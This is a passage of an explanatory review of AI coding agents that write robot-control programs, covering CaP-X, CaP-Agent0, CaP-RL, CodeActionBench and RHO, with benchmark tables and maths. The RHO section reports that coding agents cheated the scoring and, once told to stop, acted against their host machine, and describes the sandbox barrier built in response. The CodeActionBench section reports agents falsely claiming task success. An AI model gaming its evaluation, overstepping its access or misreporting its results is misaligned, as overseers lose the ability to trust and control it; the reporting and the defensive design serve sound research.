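A written reward only shapes the network that later acts, whereas in Code as Policies the program itself acts. The 2022 results did not make clear how much of the success came from the model and how much from the ready-made functions it was given. In *CaP-X*, first released in March 2026, Fu and colleagues tested the same models on the same tasks with varying amounts of help. In September 2026, Lyu and colleagues introduced CodeActionBench, which removes the depth camera and specialist neural networks that CaP-X supplies even in its hardest setting.

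### Eight amounts of help

The main CaP-X test has seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, re-stacking cubes that start in the wrong order, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 trials per task in each setting. A success rate on one task therefore has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

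The settings below whose names start with S are single-turn, and those with M are multi-turn.

| Setting | Source of object positions | Primitives | What the model learns during the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | True values from the simulator | High-level | Nothing |
| S2 | Cameras and vision networks | High-level | Nothing |
| S3 | Cameras and vision networks | Low-level, with usage examples | Nothing |
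| S4 | Cameras and vision networks | Low-level, no examples | Nothing |
| M1 | Cameras and vision networks | High-level | Printed output and error messages |
| M2 | Cameras and vision networks | High-level | As M1, plus camera images |
| M3 | Cameras and vision networks | High-level | As M1, plus a written account of what changed |
| M4 | Cameras and vision networks | Low-level, with usage examples | As M3 |

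Comparing S1 with S2 separates mistakes in planning from mistakes in vision, because only S1 has perfect perception. S3 and S4 differ only in whether the documentation includes examples of how to call each function. In the multi-turn settings the scene never resets, so a cube the robot knocks over stays where it fell.

### What a high-level primitive hides

With high-level primitives, a program for "lift the red cube" needs only a few calls. In simplified form:

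```python
position, rotation = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
goto_pose(position, rotation, z_approach=0.1)  # come down from 10 cm above
close_gripper()
goto_pose(position + up(0.2), rotation)        # lift by 20 cm
```

With low-level primitives, the model has to write out the work that `sample_grasp_pose` and `goto_pose` did:

```python
view  = get_observation()                 # colour image, depth, camera data
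masks = segment_sam3_text_prompt(view.rgb, "red cube")
mask  = highest_score(masks)
grasps, scores = plan_grasp(view.depth, view.lens, mask)
grasp = view.camera_pose @ choose(grasps, scores)  # camera's frame to robot's
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position(grasp), rotation(grasp)))
close_gripper()                           # the lift still has to follow
```

The model must also write small helpers such as `choose`, and much of this code is geometry. To find where a pixel lies in space, a program combines its place in the image, $(u, v)$, with its measured depth $z$:

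$$x = \frac{(u - c_x)\,z}{f_x}, \qquad y = \frac{(v - c_y)\,z}{f_y}.$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image, and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a point 120 pixels right of centre and 0.8 metres away lies 16 cm to the right of the camera's axis. That position is relative to the camera, so the program still has to convert it to the robot's coordinates. If the model omits this step, the program runs without an error but sends the gripper to the wrong place.

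These primitives are only relatively low-level. `segment_sam3_text_prompt` calls SAM 3, a neural network that marks the pixels matching a phrase, and `plan_grasp` calls Contact-GraspNet, which proposes ways to hold an object. Fu and colleagues' released code starts both networks automatically for most evaluations. Even in S4, then, the language model relies on other trained networks for much of the perception and for proposing grasps.

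### Success falls as the help goes

The models' average success rate fell at each step from S1 to S4. Programs crashed more often with low-level primitives, but Fu and colleagues found that crashes explained only part of the drop. Many programs ran to the end and still failed the task. Almost all the models did better in S3 than in S4. The S4 documentation gave the type and shape of every input and output, so some of the difficulty was in working out how to use the functions without an example.

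When the models had a simple instruction and no view of the scene in the re-stacking task, none wrote a program that first checked how the cubes were arranged. Fu and colleagues therefore tested all the models on this task only in the multi-turn settings.

In a single turn, no model matched the 88.5% average of the human-written programs. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote those programs with the same primitives as the models. They could run a program, read the errors and try again as often as they liked. Lifting and stacking took them less than a day each, while peg insertion and the two-arm handover took two to three weeks each. A model in S4 had only one draft, so the gap between its score and 88.5% is partly due to the humans being able to debug.

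High-level primitives also limit what a program can express. In the spill task, one model with low-level primitives wrote a program that used a vision network called Molmo to pick a point on the "brown spill" and then used SAM 3 to outline whatever was at that point. If Molmo failed, the program searched for "stain" and then for "brown liquid". The model couldn't have built that sequence with a single high-level function for finding objects. Fu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge general-purpose coding agents mainly on low-level primitives. That makes sense for measuring what the model contributes, but someone deploying a robot has no reason to withhold a function that works, and should report the result as the combined success of the model and its functions.

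### Showing the model what happened

In M1 the model receives its program's printed output and any error messages, and can then write more code. This helped most models. In one re-stacking attempt, the function that suggests grasps returned a point near the robot's base, about 65 cm from the cube, and the program sent the arm there. The log contained both positions, so on the next turn the model detected the mismatch and added a rule to ignore any suggested grasp that close to the base and use the cube's position instead.

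Adding camera images in M2 made results worse than in M1. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models get little training on code together with pictures of physical tasks. In M3, a separate vision-language model uses the images to describe the initial scene in words and then, after each turn, what changed and whether the task looks finished. This worked better than printed output alone or raw images. With the same kind of description, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level primitives than it had in a single turn with high-level ones, so for that model, feedback made up for the missing functions.

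The finding about raw images may already be out of date. The agents in CodeActionBench work directly from camera images, and the strongest one succeeds in 73.3% of attempts. Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether written descriptions would raise that figure.

### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues built an agent, CaP-Agent0, based on these results. It uses low-level primitives and written descriptions of what changed, and adds a small skill library and parallel drafts.

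To build the library, Fu and colleagues collected the successful S3 programs from all 12 models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out helper functions that kept recurring. The result was nine functions. Eight of them do standard geometry, such as turning a depth image into points in space or placing waypoints along a line. The ninth chooses the best-scoring grasp among those that come from above. If $a$ is the direction in which the gripper approaches and $\hat z$ points straight up, it accepts a grasp when

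$$-a \cdot \hat z > 0.8,$$

which means within about 37 degrees of vertical. That suits a cube on a table but not a drawer handle, which the gripper has to reach from the front. The library came from the same seven tasks on which Fu and colleagues then tested the agent, so the test isn't fully independent. With functions this general, it probably makes little difference.

At each turn, CaP-Agent0 also requests nine drafts of the program. All nine come from one model at different levels of randomness, or three each come from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model call combines the drafts into one program. After the bad grasp near the robot's base, the single-draft agent added a check for that one fault. Combined programs more often included a fallback from the start, and they needed fewer turns on average.

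The version with three models succeeded in 100% of trials at wiping, 98% at stacking, 97% at lifting and 89% at re-stacking. Its success rate was 74% for the two-arm lift, 20% for the handover and 0% for peg insertion. The average was 68.3%, about 20 points below the human programs. It matched or beat them on four of the seven tasks, but the agent could watch and correct itself during the attempt, while the human programs ran once as written. Fu and colleagues say that such programs remain brittle when a task needs continuous visual feedback during contact, as insertion does. They also tried prompting the model to distrust its logs and demand evidence that each step had worked, and the average was slightly lower, at 65.4%.

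In two further simulated tasks, the robot had to search for an object before picking it up. In 25 trials each, CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio 56% of the time and a drinks can 72% of the time. Human-written programs succeeded 36% and 72% of the time, and single-turn programs 24% and 32%. CaP-Agent0's lead over the human-written program on the radio task is five successes in 25, which could easily be luck, but its lead over single-turn programs is less likely to be. CaP-Agent0 often recovered by moving the robot to get a better view or by choosing a new grasp after knocking the can over.

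On physical robots, the agent found a lime hidden under one of three cups, completed the sum 59 + 8 with numbered blocks and put a tennis ball on top of two cubes rather than between them. These are demonstrations without success rates.

Cube-stacking trials with Gemini 3 Pro averaged 20 seconds in S2, 28 in S3 and 114 in M3. A full CaP-Agent0 trial takes about two minutes and, according to *RHO* (2026), up to 66 model calls.

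### Moved objects and changed instructions

The seven main tasks have no VLA for comparison, so Fu and colleagues used 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, to make one. LIBERO is the simulated benchmark researchers most often use to test VLAs. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects are shifted by an amount a person can hardly see. Many VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO.

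Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *LIBERO-PRO* that such a score can mean little. In one training task, the robot is told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it made almost the same movement. They concluded that the networks were largely repeating memorised motions.

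Fu and colleagues used two of LIBERO-PRO's changes. In one, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same. In the other, the instruction names a different object in the same scene, for example "put the frying pan on the stove" where training always used the moka pot. *APT* (2026) points out that a policy that repeats its training motions fails under both. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* understates the second change by describing it as rephrasing. LIBERO-PRO tests rephrasing separately, and VLAs look fairly stable on that test. But new wording doesn't affect a network that ignores the instruction, and according to Zhou and colleagues, the stability is mostly an illusion produced by overfitting.

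The table gives success rates in percent. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 trials per task. OpenVLA and π0, two older VLAs, averaged zero in every column.

| Suite | π0.5, objects moved | CaP-Agent0, objects moved | π0.5, instruction changed | CaP-Agent0, instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17 | 22 | 1 | 18 |
| Goal | 38 | 26 | 0 | 17 |
| Spatial | 20 | 12 | 1 | 14 |
| Average | 25 | 20 | under 1 | 16 |

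Over all six combinations, CaP-Agent0 leads by 18.2% to 12.8%. The whole lead comes from the changed instructions. With moved objects, the VLA was ahead by about five points. (The individual task results put π0.5 at 2% rather than 0 for changed instructions in the Goal suite, which would raise its average to just over 1% without affecting the comparison.)

The two systems' successes are also spread differently across tasks. With moved objects, π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on seven tasks and failed every trial on 18. CaP-Agent0 succeeded at least once on 27 of the 30 tasks, but its success rate never exceeded 66% on any task. Because π0.5's results are so close to all or nothing, its average depends heavily on which 30 tasks the benchmark includes, and the 1,500 trials are less informative than their number suggests. The five-point gap between the systems is therefore weak evidence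 that either copes better with moved objects.

Fu and colleagues trace many of CaP-Agent0's failures to the primitives. SAM 3 often marked a can of tomato sauce when the program requested alphabet soup. The camera's angle led to slanted grasps, and the motion software didn't avoid collisions, so the arm knocked over neighbouring objects. Better programming can work around some of these problems, but the model may well have understood the task in many of the failed trials.

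Each system had an advantage in this comparison. π0.5 had been trained on LIBERO's demonstrations of the original tasks, while CaP-Agent0 had no task-specific training but could use a depth camera and call several specialist networks. Neither system is usable at these success rates, and newer systems have overtaken both. RHO, which searches for a program before deployment, reports an average success rate of 45.0% on the same six combinations. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and newer VLA work such as APT and *Harness VLA* (2026), where agents steer a trained VLA, targets these two changes.

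### Training the programmer

In CaP-RL, Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write better robot programs. CaP-Agent0 does not train its models. Eureka also uses reinforcement learning, but not to change the language model that writes the code.

The method is called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several programs for the same task, the simulator runs them all, and each program gets a reward $r_i$. Its score is then relative to the group:

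$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight programs succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the successful ones score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the successful two. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Training used the perfect perception of S1 because, with real vision networks, a correct program might fail when a detector missed the cube, and the model would learn to avoid good code. The tests used real perception, with 100 trials per task in simulation and 25 on a physical Franka arm. Results are given as percentages.

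| Program's author | Lift, simulated | Stack, simulated | Wipe, simulated | Lift, real arm | Stack, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 93 | 73 | 100 | 92 | 84 |
| Qwen before training | 25 | 4 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen after CaP-RL | 80 | 44 | 93 | 84 | 76 |

The gains are far too large to be chance. On the real arm, the trained model succeeded at stacking in 19 of 25 trials and the human program in 21, but 25 trials are too few to tell whether one is better. The trained model stacked cubes much more reliably on the real arm than in simulation. The human program also did better there, so the physical task was probably easier.

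Fu and colleagues print programs from before and after training. The early one finds the green cube, moves the gripper 5 cm above it and opens the gripper, without ever having picked up the red cube. The later one grasps the red cube first. It also works out the height from the cubes' measured sizes, placing the centre of the red cube

$$\frac{h_{\text{red}} + h_{\text{green}}}{2}$$

above the centre of the green one, where each $h$ is a cube's height. The same code would work for cubes of other sizes. It still doesn't check whether the gripper is holding anything before it moves.

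The programs transfer well to the real arm because they only decide which functions to call and with what numbers, while the functions handle the difference between simulated and real images. For the same reason, CaP-RL provides little evidence of what the model can do by itself. The model trained with high-level primitives on three tasks, and the printed example shows that it learned to put a handful of calls in the right order and to measure instead of guessing.

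### Taking away depth and specialist vision

The low-level settings in CaP-X still give the model a depth camera, SAM 3 and Contact-GraspNet. In CodeActionBench, Lyu and colleagues remove all three, along with exact object positions and ready-made skills. The model gets colour images from cameras on the robot's head and each wrist, the cameras' positions and lens data, the robot's joint and finger readings, and tools for geometric calculations. It has to find the object in the images, work out where it is in space and decide how to hold it. The model still gets a ready-made motion planner, but the planner only prevents the robot from colliding with itself, not with the table or the objects on it.

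Without a depth camera, the model needs another way to measure distance. One is triangulation. The robot takes a picture with a wrist camera, moves the arm by a known amount and takes another, and the model marks the same point in both. For a purely sideways movement $b$ and a focal length $f$ in pixels, a point that shifts by $d$ pixels between the pictures is at distance

$$z = \frac{f\,b}{d}.$$

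With a focal length of 300 pixels and a movement of 5 cm, a shift of 50 pixels puts the object 30 cm away. If the model marks the point inaccurately and gets a shift of 45 pixels, the calculated distance is 33 cm. That 3 cm error is enough to miss a small object.

The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, triangulated in all 75 of its attempts. Claude Opus 5 more often probed, moving a gripper forward until it touched something, which can disturb the scene. The choice of tool doesn't explain the difference in success, though, because with Lyu and colleagues' own software, Opus 5 succeeded about half the time with either method.

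### The results

In the 25 tasks, a simulated robot with two arms does things like hitting a block with a hammer, hanging a mug on a rack, passing a microphone from hand to hand and opening a microwave. Each task has a limit on simulated time and on tool calls, from 28 calls for pressing a bell to 98 for putting two shoes in a box. All 25 are feasible, because Lyu and colleagues wrote a solution to each that stays within those limits, though their solutions use exact object positions that the agents never see.

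Nine combinations of model and software attempted each task three times, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded. The software, called a harness, passes messages between the model and the robot and controls what stays in the model's memory. Some combinations use OpenAI's Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code, which are commercial harnesses, and the rest share one that Lyu and colleagues wrote.

| Model (harness, if commercial) | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Median time | Median cost |
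|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex CLI) | 73.3% | 22 | 15 | 477 s | $3.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.3% | 19 | 7 | 1,193 s | $3.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 45.3% | 14 | 9 | 1,359 s | $4.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20.0% | 8 | 3 | 782 s | $0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.0% | 9 | 1 | 636 s | $3.04 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 14.7% | 6 | 2 | 1,949 s | $1.38 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 | 1 | 952 s | $1.73 |
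| Kimi K3 | 12.0% | 5 | 0 | 2,728 s | $2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.7% | 2 | 0 | 1,059 s | $1.79 |

In CodeActionBench's best result, a general-purpose model with no robot training for these tasks handled perception, measurement and grasping itself and succeeded 73.3% of the time. A few months earlier, Fu and colleagues had concluded from CaP-X that the strongest models "still depend heavily on human-provided structure". CodeActionBench suggests that this dependence is shrinking as models improve. However, the two benchmarks use different tasks, robots and rules, so the 73.3% isn't directly comparable with CaP-Agent0's 68.3%.

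Astra was also the fastest, but its median attempt took 477 seconds, and the robot was moving for only about 33 of them. The rest was spent running the model and the software. This is too slow for handling objects that roll, fall or move by themselves between commands.

Some of the gap between models comes from how they used their tool calls. A program counts as one call however many operations it contains. The four most successful combinations sent at least 85% of their calls as programs, while the other five mostly called functions one at a time and ran out of calls in 57% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol hit the limit in 52 of its 75 attempts. The weaker models might have scored higher if they had been allowed more calls. Astra was also the only model that used Codex CLI, so it's impossible to tell how much of its lead came from the model itself.

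### Where the attempts went wrong

Lyu and colleagues replayed the 491 failed attempts to find where each one first went wrong. In 280, they could not confirm that the gripper ever reached the right area. In 77, they could not confirm that the gripper held the object long enough to carry it there. In 122, the gripper reached the right place, but the robot didn't complete the step, or completed it and then undid it. Six attempts failed only because the gripper ended in the wrong state, and six remained unclear.

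The weaker models mostly failed to get to the right place. For Astra and both versions of Opus 5, more than half the failures came later, which is consistent with trouble holding on to objects, placing them precisely and keeping them there. A robot can make every commanded movement correctly and still fail if the mug slips or the block lands slightly off centre.

An agent also has to decide when it has finished and report success or failure, which ends the attempt. A hidden program then checks the result without telling the agent. Astra reported success 57 times and was right 54 times. Opus 5 with Lyu and colleagues' harness reported success 49 times and was right 36 times, so about one in four of its success reports was false. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, 19 of its 37 reports were false claims of success. A user could fairly safely rely on Astra's reports to know whether a job was done, but would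 be badly misled by Gemini's. Many failed attempts ended without a report, usually because the agent ran out of calls or time.

### One scene per task

Each CodeActionBench task uses the same arrangement of objects for every attempt and every model. Lyu and colleagues also switched off the simulator's random changes to lighting, clutter and table height. The three attempts at a task therefore show how much a model's behaviour varies on an identical scene, but not what would happen if an object, such as a mug, were 10 cm to the left.

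Astra's 75 attempts were not independent, since it solved 15 tasks every time and three never. The usual formula, which assumes independence, gives its 73.3% success rate a standard error of 5 points. Counting each task as a single observation raises the standard error to about 7.5 points, which is the better figure for estimating how Astra would do on similar tasks. Neither figure accounts for variation between arrangements of the same task.

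LIBERO-PRO shows why this matters, since VLAs that had scored above 90% saw their scores collapse when objects swapped places. The coding agents are less exposed to this failure because they had no demonstrations to memorise and must find each object afresh in the images. But a fixed scene can favour an agent in other ways, for example if the only mug in the test stands where its handle is easy to see. All 25 tasks are also simulated, and Lyu and colleagues haven't tried any of them on a physical robot.

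## RHO, which searches for a robot program before deployment

CaP-Agent0 makes up to 66 model calls in one trial, and it may have to work out the same corrections again in the next. Robotics Harness Optimization (RHO), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, AMD and Embodied Science released in June 2026, works out corrections once, in a simulator. A coding agent rewrites a program over several days, and the team freezes the best version. The frozen program calls the same low-level primitives as CaP-Agent0, including SAM 3.

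A search like this needs an agent that can manage a whole codebase. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes a similar method outside robotics, suggests that this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents improved. Other robot systems from the same year also revise programs from experience. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists several, including ASPIRE, which turns successful repairs into reusable skills.

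### One step of the search

RHO works on a repository, a folder of program files that belong together. For the seven Robosuite tasks from CaP-X, it started from a skeleton with a short main file that chose a routine by keywords in the instruction, a few shared helper functions, and empty routines for the tasks. The search then ran for 200 steps, which normally went like this:

1. RHO picks a parent from its pool of good programs and runs it on two trials.
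2. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, receives the parent's files, its scores and a report on what went wrong. The agent can edit any file, write tests, run the changed program in the simulator, read the error messages and ask a vision model what changed in the scene. It has up to 150 turns.
3. RHO runs the edited program, the child, on the same two trials.
4. If the child beats its parent, RHO runs it on all 70 practice trials, ten per task, and considers it for the pool.

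Editing several files at once helps because the parts of a robot program depend on one another. If the agent changes the coordinate frame used to calculate a grasp, a later check on that grasp may stop working without raising an error. An agent that can run the program may notice this before submitting it.

The acceptance rule in step 4 is

$$c_1 + c_2 > p_1 + p_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the child's rewards from the simulator on the two trials, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the parent's. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partial progress. Suppose the parent earns 0.3 for stacking and 0.6 for lifting, a total of 0.9. A child that earns 1.0 and 0.2 passes with 1.2, even though it has become worse at lifting. Over the whole search, 86 children passed and 77 failed. RHO skipped another 28 steps because the parent already had perfect scores on both trials, and eight steps broke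 down for technical reasons.

Two trials are very little evidence for a decision. The team found that searches with larger batches struggled to make progress, because solving even one robot task reliably is hard. But Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) got better results from larger batches in *Scale and Selection*, where they used a coding agent to improve the tools and instructions of another agent that controls a robot live. Before any edits, the robot-controlling agent succeeded on 51% of trials with unseen tasks. After 30 rounds, it succeeded on 47% when each decision was based on five trials and 67% when each was based on 100. When they accepted every edit without a test, performance on the practice trials fell at every batch size.

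RHO is probably less exposed to this problem. Wei and colleagues kept only one current version, so a program with a lucky result could replace a better one. In RHO, passing the two-trial test only gets a child into the 70-trial evaluation, which determines whether it joins the pool and whether it eventually wins.

### Why the pool keeps specialists

For each of the 70 practice trials, RHO records which programs have the best score so far. It removes a program only when other programs in the pool match its score on every trial where it was best.

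Suppose program A averages 0.9 on lifting and 0.1 on the two-arm handover, while B averages 0.3 and 0.5. A search that always improves the program with the best overall average would build on A and abandon B, even though B is the more promising start on the handover. RHO keeps both. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *optimize_anything*, the general method that RHO adapts. They argue that an average hides what each candidate is good at, and that a model given only the average tries to improve everything at once.

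The best evidence for a varied pool comes from outside robotics. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searched for better prompts on four language tasks. Keeping the best candidates for each example raised the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 5.11 for keeping the top four overall and 6.05 for always improving the top candidate.

The RHO team did not run this comparison on robots. *RHO* instead uses the winning program's family tree as evidence. The winner appeared at step 134, on one of the few productive branches. This fits the argument for variety, but it doesn't show that a search along a single line would have failed.

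When the search ends, RHO freezes the program in the pool with the highest average reward over the 70 trials.

### Separating the editing from the scoring

In early runs, coding agents cheated the scoring. After the team told one agent to stop, it acted against its host machine instead. The team concluded that instructions alone could not contain such agents, so it put a barrier between editing and scoring.

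The agent's workspace doesn't contain the scoring code, the lists of trials or the instructions for the model that judges the programs. A separate process passes approved requests to the simulator and blocks the rest. RHO also rejects any child that has altered a protected file. The judging model checks for solutions hard-coded for particular trials and comments on code quality, but the acceptance rule doesn't use its ratings. RHO withholds running time and cost from the agent so that the search doesn't favour programs that skip slow robot movements.

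In the reported run, no child triggered the file check, and the judge found no serious case of hard-coding. This is consistent with the barrier having worked, although the checks could miss unanticipated kinds of cheating. The team did not measure what would happen without the barrier.

### A tie on Robosuite

The frozen program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials, or 70.0%. CaP-Agent0 had succeeded in 478, or 68.29%. The standard error of the difference is

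$$\sqrt{\frac{0.700 \times 0.300}{700} + \frac{0.683 \times 0.317}{700}} \approx 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points, so the gap of 1.7 points is about 0.7 standard errors. This formula treats the 700 trials as one group. Calculating the error separately for each task and then combining the results gives 1.5 points, which makes the gap 1.1 standard errors. By either method, chance could easily explain it.

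The totals hide large differences between tasks. The table gives successes out of 100.

| Task | RHO | CaP-Agent0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 | +1 |
| Stack two cubes | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Re-stack cubes | 54 | 89 | −35 |
| Nut assembly (peg insertion) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 | −21 |
| Hand over between arms | 86 | 20 | +66 |

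RHO leads only because of the handover task. Without it, CaP-Agent0 would lead by 458 to 404. Which system is better therefore depends on the task, and neither can do nut assembly.

RHO may have lost some successes by freezing a single program. On the project page for *ρ Robotics Harness Optimization*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues plot the best reward that any program reached on each task during the search. One program earned full reward on all ten practice trials for re-stacking, yet the frozen program succeeded in only 54 of 100 trials. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the plot shows the best of many programs on only ten trials. But a final program that used a different specialist for each task might have done better. For this run, the team switched off GEPA's option to merge separate lines of descent.

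The search used 10% of the test trials, both for practice and for choosing the winning program. This seems to have made little difference to the final score. The winning program solved 49 of those 70 trials (70%) during the search. If it solved 49 of them again in the final test, it also solved 441 of the 630 new trials, which is also 70%. The new trials were still versions of the same seven tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the program would do on other tasks.

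A tie is still a good result for a program that runs without a language model during the trial. CaP-Agent0 scored only 24% when it had to write its program in one turn. However, RHO had spent days practising these tasks beforehand and CaP-Agent0 had not, so the two systems differed in how much work they did and when.

It is less clear how much time RHO saves in each trial, and the team did not time CaP-Agent0 on the same computer. The team moved the work out of the trial partly because model calls were slow, but the frozen program's trials still averaged 189 seconds, from 45 for stacking to 409 for nut assembly. Those times include resetting and running the simulator, processing images and logging.

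### What the winning program does

The search added 74 functions to the skeleton. Many of them deal with the ways a grasp can go wrong. For example, the program checks that the arm can reach a grasp before trying it, and also that it can reach the raised position afterwards. In simplified form, with an invented lifting height:

```python
for grasp in best_first(grasps):
    raised = move_up(grasp, 0.10)      # the same pose, 10 cm higher
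    if can_reach(grasp) and can_reach(raised):
        pick_up(grasp)
        break
```

Without the second check, the robot could close its fingers around an object and then find that it can't lift it.

Other strategies deal with imperfect vision:

- The program measures objects with quantiles instead of averages. Suppose 90 points on the top of a block are 5 cm above the table, and ten more are on the table itself because the outline has spilled over the edge. The average height is 4.5 cm, but the median is still 5 cm.
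- When SAM 3 has little confidence in its outline, the program asks Molmo to point at the object, and it tries other cameras.
- It rejects detections whose size is implausible for the object.
- It compares the results of the two networks and flags a view of the scene that seems out of date.

After the robot picks up an object, the program measures how far the object is from the centre of the gripper and corrects the target by that amount. If a check shows that a step failed, the program makes a new plan instead of repeating the old one.

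Robot programmers will recognise most of these precautions. People gave the agent the primitives and the scoring, but the agent found this combination of checks and the thresholds, such as the confidence score at which to switch networks.

### Do the long search and the separate files matter?

To test whether the search was necessary, the team gave several coding agents a single session each, with no limit on actions. The best, Codex with GPT-5.5, produced a program that succeeded 30% of the time, for $3.19. The agents tended to stop long before their programs were reliable. The comparison shows that one short session is not enough, but because the full search cost nearly 900 times as much, it doesn't show that RHO's search is better than other ways of spending the same money.

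The team also tried other forms of program. A behaviour tree arranges checks and actions in a fixed branching structure. A finite state machine is always in one of a set of named states, such as "approaching" or "holding", with rules for moving between them.

| Form of program | Coding agent's model | Steps | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several files | GPT-5.5 | 200 | $2,821 | 70.0% |
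| Single file | GPT-5.5 | 250 | $1,665 | 63.9% |
| Behaviour tree | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 150 | $124 | 33.9% |
| State machine | Qwen3.6-27B, run locally | 200 | $0 | 18.1% |

The results for the multi-file and single-file programs differ by 43 trials out of 700, too many to attribute to luck in the trials alone. But the team ran each search only once, and another run could easily produce a better or worse program. The single-file search also restarted partway through to focus on the hard tasks.

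The last two rows are weak evidence about structure because the models were weaker, as Elmaaroufi and colleagues acknowledge on the project page. Comparing searches that used the same model is fairer. Qwen reached 35.0% when it could organise the code freely, about twice its score with a state machine, but the amount of testing also differed. With the state machine, Qwen's agent ran its programs only five times during the whole search and never requested visual feedback. It ran them 61 times in the free-form search, and GPT-5.5's agent ran its programs 576 times in the winning search.

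A separate experiment gives better evidence for letting the agent edit more than one kind of file. The team applied RHO to a simulated robot controlled live by GPT-5.1, which used three tools to see and move. On 21 difficult test tasks, each run three times, the average score rose from 23.5% to 44.3% when RHO could rewrite both the prompt and the tools' code, and from 25.8% to 37.6% when it could rewrite only the prompt.

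Both versions corrected the original prompt, which had left and right reversed. Only the version with access to the tools could make the vision tool compare an object's pixels with the requested colour, so that a red cube would not be identified as yellow. That version raised the score for sorting objects into groups from 0% to 37.5%. The prompt-only version got slightly worse at sorting but was much better than the other version at building towers.

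### What the search cost

The $2,821 estimate is based on token counts and GPT-5.5's public prices and excludes the cost of the judging and vision models. The search took 79.4 hours on a machine with two high-end GPUs.

The cost estimate may be too high because it is based on 89 million cached tokens out of 625 million. Repeated input that a provider has cached costs a tenth of the normal price, and separate records list 373 million cached tokens for the retained programs alone. If those records are right, the bill would be at most about $1,540.

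Even the higher figure is small per attempt if the robot repeats the same tasks often. Over 10,000 attempts, it comes to 28 cents each, plus the cost of running the robot and its vision networks. For a one-time job, an agent that works live would be much cheaper.

### Moved objects and changed instructions

For the LIBERO-PRO tests, the team ran another search on the original LIBERO tasks, without human demonstrations, and then froze the program. The frozen program succeeded in 1,351 of 3,000 trials on the modified tasks, or 45.0%, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0 and 12.8% for π0.5.

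| Suite | RHO, objects moved | CaP-Agent0, objects moved | RHO, instruction changed | CaP-Agent0, instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12 | 22 | 37 | 18 |
| Goal | 51 | 26 | 56 | 17 |
| Spatial | 53 | 12 | 62 | 14 |

This lead is far too large to be explained by chance in the trials, and it appears in five of the six combinations. But RHO, unlike CaP-Agent0, had practised on the original versions of these tasks. The program's success also varied by task. With moved objects, it put a bowl on the stove in all 50 trials but failed every trial on seven of the 30 tasks.

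RHO did worst when the robot had to put a grocery item in a basket and the item was not in its usual place. The vision networks still found the item. In 325 of the 439 failures, the robot missed the grasp, and a function called `verify_grasp_lift` wrongly reported that it had succeeded. This function looked for the item again and accepted matches with a confidence of about 0.02, which could be a different object or noise near the gripper. The robot then moved to the basket and opened its empty gripper. In the other 114 failures, the robot used all 12 attempts on grasps that the search had fitted to the item's usual position.

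The coding agent had added the faulty check and the list of grasps during the search. Over about 30 steps, the program grew from 427 lines to 2,016 and gained more special cases for particular products. When the items were moved, it succeeded about a third of the time on barbecue sauce and orange juice, which had their own code, and never on ketchup or cream cheese, which did not. A program can overfit its practice tasks much as a neural network can, but here the team could find the lines responsible.

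The 45.0% is no longer the highest score for a frozen program on LIBERO-PRO tests. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a program that a similar search built around π0.5 succeeded in 97.1% of 240 trials. π0.5 alone succeeded in 49.6% of those trials, about four times its rate in the CaP-X selection, so the two sets of tests differ in difficulty.

The RHO team ran all its experiments in simulation. They expect the programs to work on real robots after someone adapts the vision functions and re-tunes the constants that the search fitted to the simulator. That could take considerable work, since moving a grocery item about 16 cm across the same simulated table made many of the fitted grasps fail.

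## ACE-CaP-0, whose programs are developed on a real robot and then frozen

*RHO* did all the reasoning before deployment, but its team tested the frozen program only in simulation. A physical robot can instead wait while a model chooses each action. By late 2026, research teams had tried both approaches on real arms, and choosing each action with a model worked better in the first direct comparison.

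### A model in the control loop

Jia and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their agent, which built the block pyramid, succeeded in 64 of 70 trials across eight task configurations, with objects starting in new random positions each time. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, turned dice to a requested face, threw an object at a target and fitted together parts with less than a millimetre of play on each side. Its worst result was three successes in five trials, for folding both ends of a towel inwards at once.

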